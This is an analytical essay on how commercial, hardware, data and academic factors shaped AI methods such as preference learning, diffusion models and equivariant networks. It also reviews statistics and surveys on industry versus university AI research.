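Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a statistical formula in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If option A scores one point more than option B, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer A. The agent then trains to earn high scores. University researchers had also trained agents on human ratings and comparisons before 2017.

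OpenAI later applied the method to language models. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, because questions in internet text are sometimes followed by more questions. In 2022 the company trained a model called InstructGPT using people's rankings of answers, many of them to prompts from its customers. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

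Commercial use changed the purpose of the method, which was originally developed for other reasons. Judges first compared a simulated robot's movements and later compared answers that a customer might receive. Some companies, such as Cursor, now also retrain their models on what users accept.

### Diffusion models from physics

Diffusion models produce most AI-generated images. In 2015 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Stanford, and colleagues took the idea from statistical physics, which describes how a drop of ink spreads through water until no trace of its shape is left. A network can learn to reverse such a process if each step is small enough, because the reverse of each step then has a simple mathematical form.

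The method first destroys an image gradually. If x is the brightness of a pixel, one step is

new x = √(1 − β) × old x + √β × random noise

where β is a small number. With β = 0.02, the original brightness keeps about 99 percent of its strength after one step. After 500 steps it keeps

0.98^250 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6 percent, and the image is almost pure noise. A network trains on the noisy images by estimating the noise in them, for which the right answer is known because the program added it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at a time.

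Early results from diffusion were modest. Over the next five years, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley improved the method until its images rivalled the best available. Companies then trained much larger versions on pictures and captions from the web, and by 2022 several had image generators that used the method. One of these, Stable Diffusion, relied on research at a university in Munich and on compute from Stability AI.

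The history of image diffusion is poor evidence that methods come from product demand, since there was hardly a market for generated images in 2015. It fits the explanation based on compute and data much better. Image diffusion also suited existing hardware, because the network that estimates the noise can be an ordinary convolutional network or transformer.

Koch and Peterson's claim that there were essentially no major innovations in neural network design between 2017 and 2021 needs correcting. Networks with built-in symmetries developed rapidly in those years. Diffusion models also became competitive then, although diffusion could be considered a way of training a network rather than a new design for one.

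### A rotated molecule

Scientists often know something about the answer before they have any data. Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom in a molecule, and the force on one atom is (3, 0), meaning it points right with a strength of 3. If a chemist turns the whole molecule a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the force must turn with it and become (0, 3), while the molecule's energy must stay the same. An ordinary network doesn't have these rules built in, so it may give an unrelated answer for the new coordinates.

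Mathematicians call the required property of the forces equivariance. If R is any rotation, x the positions of the atoms and f the network, then

f(Rx) = R f(x)

so rotating the input and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then rotating the output. A convolutional network has a similar property for shifts, since moving a digit to the left moves the filter's response to the left.

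One way to teach a network about rotation is to train it on each molecule in many random orientations. This is simple, but turning a molecule in steps of 10 degrees gives 36 orientations around a single axis, and the network may still be slightly inconsistent between them. Another way is to give the network only the distances between atoms, which rotation does not change. An equivariant network also uses directions, but it allows only calculations whose results rotate correctly with the input, so it satisfies the equivariance equation exactly even before training.

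Taco Cohen and Max Welling at the University of Amsterdam published an influential version of equivariant networks for images in 2016. Two years later, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Google extended the idea to atoms in three dimensions. The motive was scientific. Hogg and Villar list invariances, which are properties that stay the same under a change such as rotation, among the principles that a new physical theory has to satisfy. Data were also scarce, because calculating the forces on a molecule from quantum mechanics takes a lot of computation. Equivariant networks helped because they could learn from far fewer examples.

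The 2020 version of AlphaFold had rotational symmetry built into the part that places a protein's atoms. AlphaFold 3 dropped this in 2024. It uses a diffusion model that works directly on the atoms' coordinates and learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. DeepMind's researchers found that the built-in symmetry was unnecessary and that removing it simplified the model. The older design also depended on the regular backbone that all amino acids share, which was awkward for a model that also had to handle drugs, DNA and metal ions. AlphaFold 3 kept other built-in structure, including a component that processes information about pairs of positions in the molecule. It sometimes makes errors that built-in rules could have prevented, such as giving a molecule the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one.

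### Physics or scale

Researchers don't yet know whether built-in physics is still worth having when data are plentiful. In 2024 Johann Brehmer and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm compared equivariant and ordinary transformers on simulations of colliding objects. With enough training on rotated examples, the ordinary model could overcome its greater need for data, but the equivariant model was more accurate at every compute budget they tried. Cohen, a pioneer of the equivariant method, was one of the researchers, and results for colliding objects may not hold for molecules.

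A 2025 study from Aditi Krishnapriyan's group at Berkeley found contrary evidence. The researchers trained an ordinary transformer, with no built-in symmetry or list of neighbouring atoms, on atomic coordinates from a very large collection of molecular calculations. With the same training compute, its errors for energies and forces were competitive with those of a leading equivariant network. The transformer also learned to pay less attention to more distant atoms.

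A model with low error on single molecules may still not be good enough for simulating how atoms move. Physical forces conserve energy, so an atom that travels around a loop should not gain any. A network that predicts forces directly can break this rule slightly at every step. Over a million steps, small energy gains can add up until the simulated molecule heats up for no physical reason. Filippo Bigi, Marcel Langer and Michele Ceriotti in Lausanne documented problems of this kind. The usual remedy is to have the network predict the energy and to calculate the forces from the energy's slope, which guarantees conservation but takes more compute.

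Large-scale training and built-in physics can be combined. In 2025 Meta released UMA, a family of models trained on hundreds of millions of atomic structures that still had rotational symmetry built into their design. The evidence so far suggests that scale can replace some built-in physics, particularly symmetries that are easy to teach by example. Conservation laws are harder to give up, because errors too small to affect a test score can still lead to a wrong result in a simulation.

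### Searching for formulas

Symbolic regression, the method that Vafa and colleagues used to look for Newton's law in a network's predictions, is the clearest example of a method designed for scientific understanding. Its output is a formula that a person can read. In the late 1970s Pat Langley at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that rediscovered Kepler's law relating a planet's distance from the sun to the length of its year. With distance a in units of the Earth's and time T in years, the law is

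T = a^1.5

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, and 5.2^1.5 = 11.86, which is the length of its year.

Many later programs imitate evolution. They start with random formulas, keep those that fit the data well without being too long, and make new ones by changing or combining the survivors. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell used this approach to recover laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. They also turned the method into commercial software.

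It has remained a specialist's tool, partly because the number of possible formulas grows so fast. With the four arithmetic operations and three symbols, there are about 31 million ways to write a formula with five operations and about three quadrillion with ten, so doubling the compute barely helps. Formulas of different shapes are also harder to process in bulk than the large, regular multiplications in a neural network. The product explanation would account for the method staying small, since it has few customers, but so would the explanations from scale and from hardware, so this case doesn't help choose between them.

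### Chips that select ideas

Hooker's best evidence is the long delay before neural networks succeeded. Researchers had most of the necessary parts by 1989, including backpropagation and convolutional networks, but more than twenty years passed before the field widely accepted deep networks. General-purpose processors were too slow at the required multiplications. Several groups built specialized machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for improving such hardware until gamers unintentionally provided one.

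Suitable hardware can also greatly reduce the money needed to train a model. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. Hooker points out that another team did comparable work a year later with two processor cores and four GPUs. This weakens the view that only the largest companies could have developed deep learning in its early years.

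Hardware has also held back ideas from the largest companies. In 2017, Hinton and colleagues at Google introduced capsule networks, which were meant to deal better with objects seen from different angles. They ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, whose designers had concentrated on the operations used in existing commercial networks. Hooker argues that this made it hard for researchers to find out whether capsule networks were better. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, which generates text by gradually removing noise, because chipmakers are now optimizing for transformers.

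Part of the hardware argument is also about products, because a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million to develop when Hooker wrote, and few companies will spend that on an idea without customers. But GPUs were commercial products for a market unrelated to AI, so commercial demand can shape a method even if no one in that market wants the method.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers have some influence over hardware, because they can create demand for chips still in development by writing software for them. Hardware has also been designed to suit existing methods, as when Google built its TPU for neural networks. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on a different chip. Without knowing that, nobody can say how much the hardware lottery has held back research.

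### Shared tasks, data and code

The practice of competing on shared data owes more to the American military than to internet companies. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the military's research agency, had little money for speech recognition and doubted researchers' promises. According to Koch and Peterson, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a contest in which teams would transcribe recordings they had not heard before. The team with the most accurate program would win the funding, and all teams had to share their methods.

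The first contest, in 1987, matched a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly, then won clearly against a larger field the next year, which settled a years-long debate between the two approaches.

DARPA, a US government agency, chose tasks with obvious military and commercial uses, such as transcription and translation. It thereby pushed the field towards practical prediction well before internet companies dominated it, and the resulting methods suited those companies very well. The 2021 paper's contrast between science and industry leaves out the government's role.

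Others soon copied the format. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a graduate student named David Aha put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a contributor to *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks the stigma around neural networks was so strong that without ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept them, or might still not accept them.

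Donoho goes further, arguing that if AlexNet had not existed, other methods could have produced similar progress with the same investment and the same habits of sharing. He cites a later design that is easier to explain and needs much less computation, and says it could have matched AlexNet's jump in accuracy in 2012. Koch and Peterson disagree, arguing that other kinds of model could not exploit GPUs and large datasets to the same extent. Matching AlexNet in 2012 would not settle this, because a rival method would also have had to keep improving through ten years of growth.

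The history of protein structure prediction gives Donoho's explanation some support but also shows its limits. CASP, the contest that AlphaFold won, began in 1994, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The task and data were public for a quarter of a century before the large jump in accuracy. Sharing the task and data let a newcomer like DeepMind compete and let everyone recognize its success, but it did not supply the ideas or the compute. Donoho could answer that contestants did not always share their code, a practice he considers essential.

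He also expected scaling alone to stop improving AI, since training costs could not grow another hundredfold or thousandfold as they had in the previous decade. Companies have kept scaling up since 2023, and AI has continued to advance very quickly, including at companies that publish neither their best models nor their training data. Although these companies still build on methods that others shared earlier, their progress shows that open sharing isn't necessary for every stage of fast progress.

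### Inventing a method and scaling it up

The histories look different depending on whether one asks who had the idea or who made it large.

| Method | Early problem | Where the idea took shape | What helped it grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Vision, then postcodes and cheques | A public broadcaster and a company | ImageNet and gaming chips |
| Transformer | Translation | A company, after university work on attention | Parallel chips and text from the web |
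| Learning from preferences | Goals that are hard to write down | A non-profit and a company, after university work | Demand for helpful chatbots |
| Diffusion models | Learning the patterns in complex data | Universities | Image generators |
| Networks with built-in symmetries | Images and molecules | Universities, with some company researchers | Large sets of molecular calculations |
| Symbolic regression | Finding scientific laws | Universities | It has stayed small |

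Product goals are much easier to find in the last column than in the first two. Product problems clearly influenced the early design of the transformer and of the convolutional network that read cheques. For preference learning and diffusion, they mainly determined what companies did with an existing idea. The claim that product goals drove "much of the recent innovation" is therefore too vague to test without defining innovation. It is fairly well supported if innovation includes making a promising method large and reliable, and much less so if innovation means having the idea.

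Scaling up took technical work as well as money. The Toronto team had to write fast code for GPUs, and OpenAI had to work out how to collect consistent judgements from many people. Companies also had a reason to scale models up beyond being able to afford it. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because some improvement was guaranteed, whereas an intellectual breakthrough was unpredictable. A company that has to justify its investments has good reason to prefer a predictable gain. In that sense, a commercial goal favoured methods that improve steadily with size, even when nobody had designed them for a product.

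The preference for accuracy also reinforced itself. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how contests rewarded large networks for their accuracy, while the networks' opacity made them harder to judge by any other means. Scientific aims such as explanation became less influential as a result, though nobody had decided against them.

### Other methods, other stories

These six histories were chosen to include both companies and universities, so they can't show what share of methods came from each. A different selection could make either side look dominant. For example, Microsoft researchers invented residual networks, which made it possible to train much deeper models, and Google researchers developed a popular way to represent words as lists of numbers. University researchers developed long short-term memory, the leading recurrent network for many years, and generative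 adversarial networks, which made the best artificial images before diffusion models.

The starting date of a history matters as much as the selection of methods. A history of the transformer that begins in 2017 is about Google, but one that begins in 2014 also covers research in Montreal. A history of convolutional networks can begin with Fukushima's work at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, with later work at the American telephone company AT&T, or with the earlier neuroscience experiments on cats that inspired Fukushima.

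Researchers' motives are harder to establish than the dates of their work. A paper gives the reasons its authors expect readers to accept, and a researcher may take a company job for the computers and pursue an old interest there. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), based on interviews with twelve researchers in universities and companies, found that motives and values differed between companies. Work recruited participants through referrals from other participants and warned that they did not represent the field.

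Histories of successful methods also leave out projects that companies cancelled and ideas that universities could not afford to test. If commercial goals shaped AI methods mainly by steering funding away from some work, the evidence would be in these omitted cases.

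## Counts and surveys of who builds AI and what they value

Counts of models, papers and people cover far more of AI research than six histories can. The most widely used counts come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's HAI institute. Of 95 notable models from 2025, companies developed 87, universities developed one, and companies and universities developed five together. The other two came from elsewhere. Yet universities wrote 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, while companies wrote 11.5 percent.

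### Models and papers

Stanford HAI found about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024. University researchers can publish six times as much as companies while training hardly any of the leading models, because a publication need not introduce a notable model. It can present a new theorem, compare old methods or test somebody else's model on medical scans.

Staff at the research group Epoch AI choose the models on the list by hand. A model qualifies by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or attracting many citations. Stanford HAI, which used a copy of the list from February 2026, warns that the list is not a census. The criteria probably favour companies in recent years. By February 2026, models from 2025 had had little time to attract citations or become historically significant, so most of those listed must have qualified by advancing the state of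 the art, which now tends to take more compute than a university can afford.

Entries in the list also go to whoever trained a model, not whoever invented its methods. If a university group invents a better way to train networks and a company uses it in its next model, the company gets the entry. OpenAI had 19 entries for 2025, and several of them may share most of their methods. So although the figure of 87 out of 95 is good evidence about who trains leading models, it is weak evidence about who invents methods.

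Among the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, companies working alone wrote 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024. These counts exclude joint work. Google contributed to seven of the top 100 for 2024, so it must have written at least one of them with others.

Companies may also be publishing less of what they know. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their largest models. Nobody can cite a method that a company keeps secret, so counts of papers may understate what companies contribute to methods, while counts of models overstate it.

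Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, studied who funded AI research by searching the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Their database did not include NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Companies funded 4 percent of the papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The company figures are a lower bound on company involvement, since authors sometimes forget to mention a funder or choose not to. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) found that researchers did not sufficiently disclose conflicts of interest.

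The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas put more weight on the share of papers with a high impact, which was 12 percent for company-funded papers, 4 percent for papers with other funding and 2 percent for unfunded papers. That share is less reliable than the median because it is each group's h-index (the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers.

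Dividing in this way penalizes large groups. Suppose that in a group of N papers, the number with at least c citations is 10 × N / c. Setting that number equal to c gives

h = √(10 × N)

A group of 1,000 papers might have an h-index of 100, or 10 percent of its papers, while a group of 4,000 equally good papers would have an h-index of 200, or 5 percent. About five times as many papers had public or non-profit funding as had company funding, so some of the gap comes from the difference in group size.

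The medians do not have this problem, but researchers cite papers for many reasons. Those who use PyTorch, a free software library from Meta, usually cite the paper that introduced it, even if they have no interest in Meta's research priorities. Funding also explains very little of the variation in citations between papers. The correlation was 0.133, and its square gives the share of variation explained, which is less than 2 percent, not the 13.3 percent that Gnewuch and Ruas state.

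### People and compute

Companies have also hired many people who might otherwise have done research at universities. Stanford HAI uses an annual survey of computing departments to report where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada find work. Of those who went into industry, academia or government, 49 percent chose industry in 2010, 70 percent in 2020 and 77 percent in 2022. By 2024 the share had fallen to 65 percent.

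Industry's share fell because more graduates entered academia. Their number rose from 79 in 2022 to 145 in 2024, while the number entering industry rose only from 280 to 288. Almost twice as many still went to industry as to academia in 2024. The survey covers first jobs in two countries and does not track professors who leave later. Graduates also take what they learned to their employers, so a method that a company publishes may have begun in doctoral work.

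Once at a company, researchers can try far more than the released models suggest. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated for Epoch AI how much three companies spent on the training runs that produced their released models. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their total research spending on compute when they listed their shares. For the training runs, Denain and Wu converted estimates of compute into money:

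cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A typical chip in their calculation can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. If a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves a quarter of that speed, it takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, and at $2 an hour it costs about $2.2 million. They obtained these results:

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
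|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are rough. A single MiniMax video model could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and leaving out that family of models would cut the company's share to about 12 percent. The rest of the spending covered experiments, synthetic data, basic research and training models that the companies never released, and the disclosures don't separate these costs.

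Even so, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research for every dollar on a final run. Researchers use trials to learn which ideas work at a large scale, so a university that could pay for one final run would still lack the money to find out what to run. The figures therefore support the explanation that companies led in developing methods because they could afford more compute. But the figures don't separate trials by purpose. They may include both an experiment that tested a feature for paying customers and one that tested why a training method fails.

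Denain and Wu point out that a lagging company can skip many of the trials, and some of this cost, by learning from the leaders' publications or simply from knowing that something is possible. Universities can do the same if the leaders publish.

### Whether company research is narrower

If companies do most of the expensive research, they may also steer researchers towards a smaller range of subjects. This would be a narrowing of AI research itself, whereas Hao and colleagues measured narrowing among scientists who use AI. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of it in the abstracts of AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020.

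They used an algorithm that groups words into topics based on which words appear in the same abstracts. One topic contained "revenue", "ads" and "click", and another contained "clinical", "patients" and "healthcare". They removed topics made of generic academic phrases, which left more than 550. They then measured diversity in three ways.

Balance depends only on how evenly papers are spread over the topics. Rao–Stirling diversity also takes account of how different the topics are:

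diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of one × share of the other × distance between them)

Two topics are far apart if they rarely occur in the same papers. Suppose one laboratory does half its work on recognizing photographs and half on recognizing videos, with a distance of 0.2 between the two. Another divides its work equally between photographs and the law, with a distance of 0.9. Their balance is identical, but their Rao–Stirling scores are

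photographs and videos: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

photographs and law: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225

The third measure, from the economist Martin Weitzman, adds up the distances between topics and ignores how much work each receives. A laboratory that did 99 percent of its work on photographs and 1 percent on law would get the same score as one that split its work evenly between them. The first laboratory's Rao–Stirling score would be only about 0.009.

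Measured by balance and Rao–Stirling diversity, AI research as a whole became much more varied after 2012 and then levelled off from about 2017, which is closer to stagnation than to narrowing. Both measures use shares, and a topic's share can fall while the number of papers on it grows. For example, if ethics papers increase from 100 out of 1,000 to 500 out of 10,000, their number grows fivefold but their share halves.

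To compare companies with everyone else, Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that involved a company and 1,000 that did not. The company papers were less diverse on all three measures, however the researchers set up the calculation. The evidence is weaker for individual organizations. For 188 organizations with many AI papers, the researchers estimated the difference between companies and others in 18 ways, adjusting for how many papers each had published. Fifteen estimates pointed to narrower research at companies, but only five were more than twice their standard error.

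After the same adjustment for size, the organizations with the least diverse research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Universities like these also collaborated most with companies. The companies may have drawn them towards deep learning, or ambitious researchers in both places may have chosen the methods that were working best.

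The differences in subject matter fit commercial interests fairly well. Companies did relatively more work on recommendation systems, advertising, language and efficient use of GPUs, while universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. But universities also did relatively more on self-driving vehicles, which have obvious commercial value. Companies did relatively more on adversarial attacks, which alter an input to fool a model. They have good reason to study attacks that outsiders could use against their products, but concern about safety is also a good reason to study them.

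Gnewuch and Ruas checked this more recently, with data to 2022. Ten fields received 77 percent of the citations in company-funded papers, 75 percent in papers with other funding and 72 percent in unfunded papers. The gaps are small, and the researchers seem to have picked the ten fields that company-funded papers cited most. That choice would produce such gaps even if all three groups concentrated their citations equally.

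The paper also describes company-funded research as increasingly insular, although publicly funded papers and unfunded papers each favoured their own group more strongly. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than other papers cited them. They also cited slightly newer work, with an average age of 4.8 years compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. This difference of about three months is poor evidence that companies have led the field to neglect older work.

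### What influential papers value

A count of topics doesn't show what researchers consider good work on a topic. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) define a value as any property that a paper presents as desirable in research. They read, line by line, the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions of the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They started with a list of ethical principles and added other values as they found them.

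Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 percent of the papers. Other common values were generalization (89 percent), building on past work (88 percent), quantitative evidence (85 percent), efficiency (84 percent) and novelty (77 percent). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no need of society, and 98 percent mentioned no potential harm from the work.

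These results support part of the 2021 paper's account, which holds that AI developers judge models mainly by how well they generalize. But Birhane and colleagues use "generalization" more broadly, to include claims that a method works on other datasets and tasks, and some of those would count as extrapolation. They also found that papers rarely justified their choice of tasks or showed that the results would hold beyond them.

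Performance nearly always meant accuracy averaged over equally weighted predictions. A model that gets 95 common cases right and five rare ones wrong scores 95 percent, whether the rare cases are unusual storms or patients from a small minority. Most papers that praised efficiency did so because it allowed larger models or more data, and only 15 percent of them cited low resource needs as a benefit.

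Over the same decade, the share of papers with at least one author at a company rose from 24 percent in 2008–2009 to 55 percent in 2018–2019. If funding counts as a tie along with employment, 79 percent of the 2018–2019 papers had a tie to a company and 81 percent had one to a university.

The two findings together do not establish that companies brought these values to the field. Birhane and colleagues report the values for all 100 papers combined, not for company and university papers separately, and they leave comparisons between years to later work. Papers that valued performance were also the norm before internet companies dominated the field, because military funders had rewarded accuracy in contests from the 1980s. The study also sampled the most-cited papers, which reflect what other researchers admired, and those researchers may have admired performance wherever they worked.

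Judging values takes a good deal of interpretation. Pairs of readers agreed 87 percent of the time on whether a value was present, but much of that agreement was easy to reach because most values are absent from most sentences. A statistic that corrects for chance agreement gave 0.45, where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. Readers agreed more closely on how the values ranked across all the papers, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the label on any one sentence.

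*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a similar idea to many more papers by using software to label the abstracts. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it missed values expressed in subtle ways, so the labels in this larger sample may be less accurate. The paper lists whether the values are associated with particular sources of funding as a question for future research.

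### Twelve researchers on their own work

Researchers can describe pressures that their papers don't mention. In the summer of 2016, Work asked twelve machine learning researchers in Britain, Canada and the United States why they had chosen a university or a company, and how the growth of company research was affecting the field. Researchers in both universities and companies gave freedom as a main reason.

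One interviewee who had left a university for a company had felt more pressure on the direction of their research at the university, because "in academia you're always under pressure to produce the next paper". Others valued not having to apply for grants. But that freedom depended on the employer. One interviewee was returning to a university because their company had turned to short-term work for clients, and another had gone back after their company laid off an entire research group.

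The best evidence of industry's influence came from a university researcher who said reviewers had rejected papers for lacking experiments on Atari video games, a test DeepMind had made famous. The reviewers may have had no connection with the company, but its success had changed what they expected of a good paper. Counts of company authors or funding would not show this kind of influence, because the rejected paper and the reviewer could both come from universities.

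Opinions differed on how far this went. One researcher at a company thought that very few university projects had changed course because of industry's interest. About a third of the interviewees distinguished applied work at companies from theoretical work at universities. A researcher who shared that view thought companies cared much more about making things work than about why they worked, which is almost exactly the contrast in the 2021 paper. Someone at a company disputed this and enjoyed analysing why a method had succeeded.

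The interviewees also disagreed about resources. Some said certain research with very large datasets was possible only at a company. Others at companies played down the advantage, since they had to prove their findings on public data anyway. This second view is harder to hold now because training runs have grown so much since 2016. We can learn from so few interviews how an influence works, but not how common it is.

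### Free tools and neglected subjects

Those who defend industry's role can point to the tools and code it shares as well as its money. Students can use PyTorch, for example, without paying Meta. Company papers were also more likely than others to belong to a topic about source code and the code-sharing site GitHub, which Klinger and colleagues take as a sign that company researchers release more code. That was in 2020, well before most leading models were released without training code.

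Companies also contribute problems that people face outside the laboratory. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier work in which companies gained access to new academic results and academics learned about practical difficulties that could suggest new research. Such collaboration is common, as 60 percent of the company papers Klinger and colleagues studied had at least one university author.

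Company research may also be good. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study of AI conference papers and 173 notable models. The study found that papers from company teams were more likely to be highly cited and to change the direction of later work, and that these teams proposed more of the record-setting models.

The concern is that AI research may neglect unprofitable subjects. Gnewuch and Ruas compare this to the drug industry, whose investments can overlook the needs of people with low incomes. New antibiotics, which sell poorly, are a similar case. In AI research, the subjects at risk would include health, law and methods for people with little data.

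Universities work on these subjects, so companies' lack of interest doesn't by itself mean the subjects are neglected. The risk is that universities may follow the companies. Papers involving a company received about twice as many citations as others, and a gap remained after Klinger and colleagues allowed for differences in topic. A young researcher who needs citations to get a job therefore has a reason to work on whatever companies are working on.

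Free tools can have the same effect. A software library built for large neural networks saves a poor laboratory months of work on those networks but may be of little use for other methods. Such tools can widen access to research while narrowing what people study, which is the software side of Hooker's hardware lottery.

Variety is not always worth protecting, however. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of it may come from inertia, as when researchers keep using older methods because they lack the skills or computers for newer ones. Their data stop in 2020, when critics were warning that the field had committed to deep learning too early. Deep learning's progress since then has made that commitment look like a good choice for performance. That progress is less reassuring for medicine or law, where people need more from a method than accuracy.

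### A field without the companies

None of these studies can show which methods researchers would have developed without industry. If a company hires a team of university researchers before they start building a model they have planned, and they build the same model at the company, it counts as industry work although the method hasn't changed. If a company pays for a university project that nobody else would have funded, the project counts as university work although the method would not exist without the company. The data surely contain errors of both kinds, and the counts can't show which is more common.

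Comparisons of topics have a similar problem. A company that wants to improve its translations will hire people who already study language, so its papers will cover a narrower range of topics than a university's even if it never influences anyone's choice of subject. Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive for this reason, and suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their topics change.

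Such a study would be better than a count, particularly if it compared people who moved with similar people who stayed. It would also be useful to study the sudden closure of a company laboratory, like the one that sent Work's interviewee back to a university, because the researchers did not choose when to leave. But people who stayed at universities use the companies' software, train on the same chips and face reviewers who ask for Atari results. If industry has changed the whole field, those who moved and those who stayed may look alike, and the comparison would make industry's influence seem small.

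A researcher's employer is also a poor guide to the purpose of their research. Many of Work's interviewees said their research had not fundamentally changed when they moved from a university to a company.
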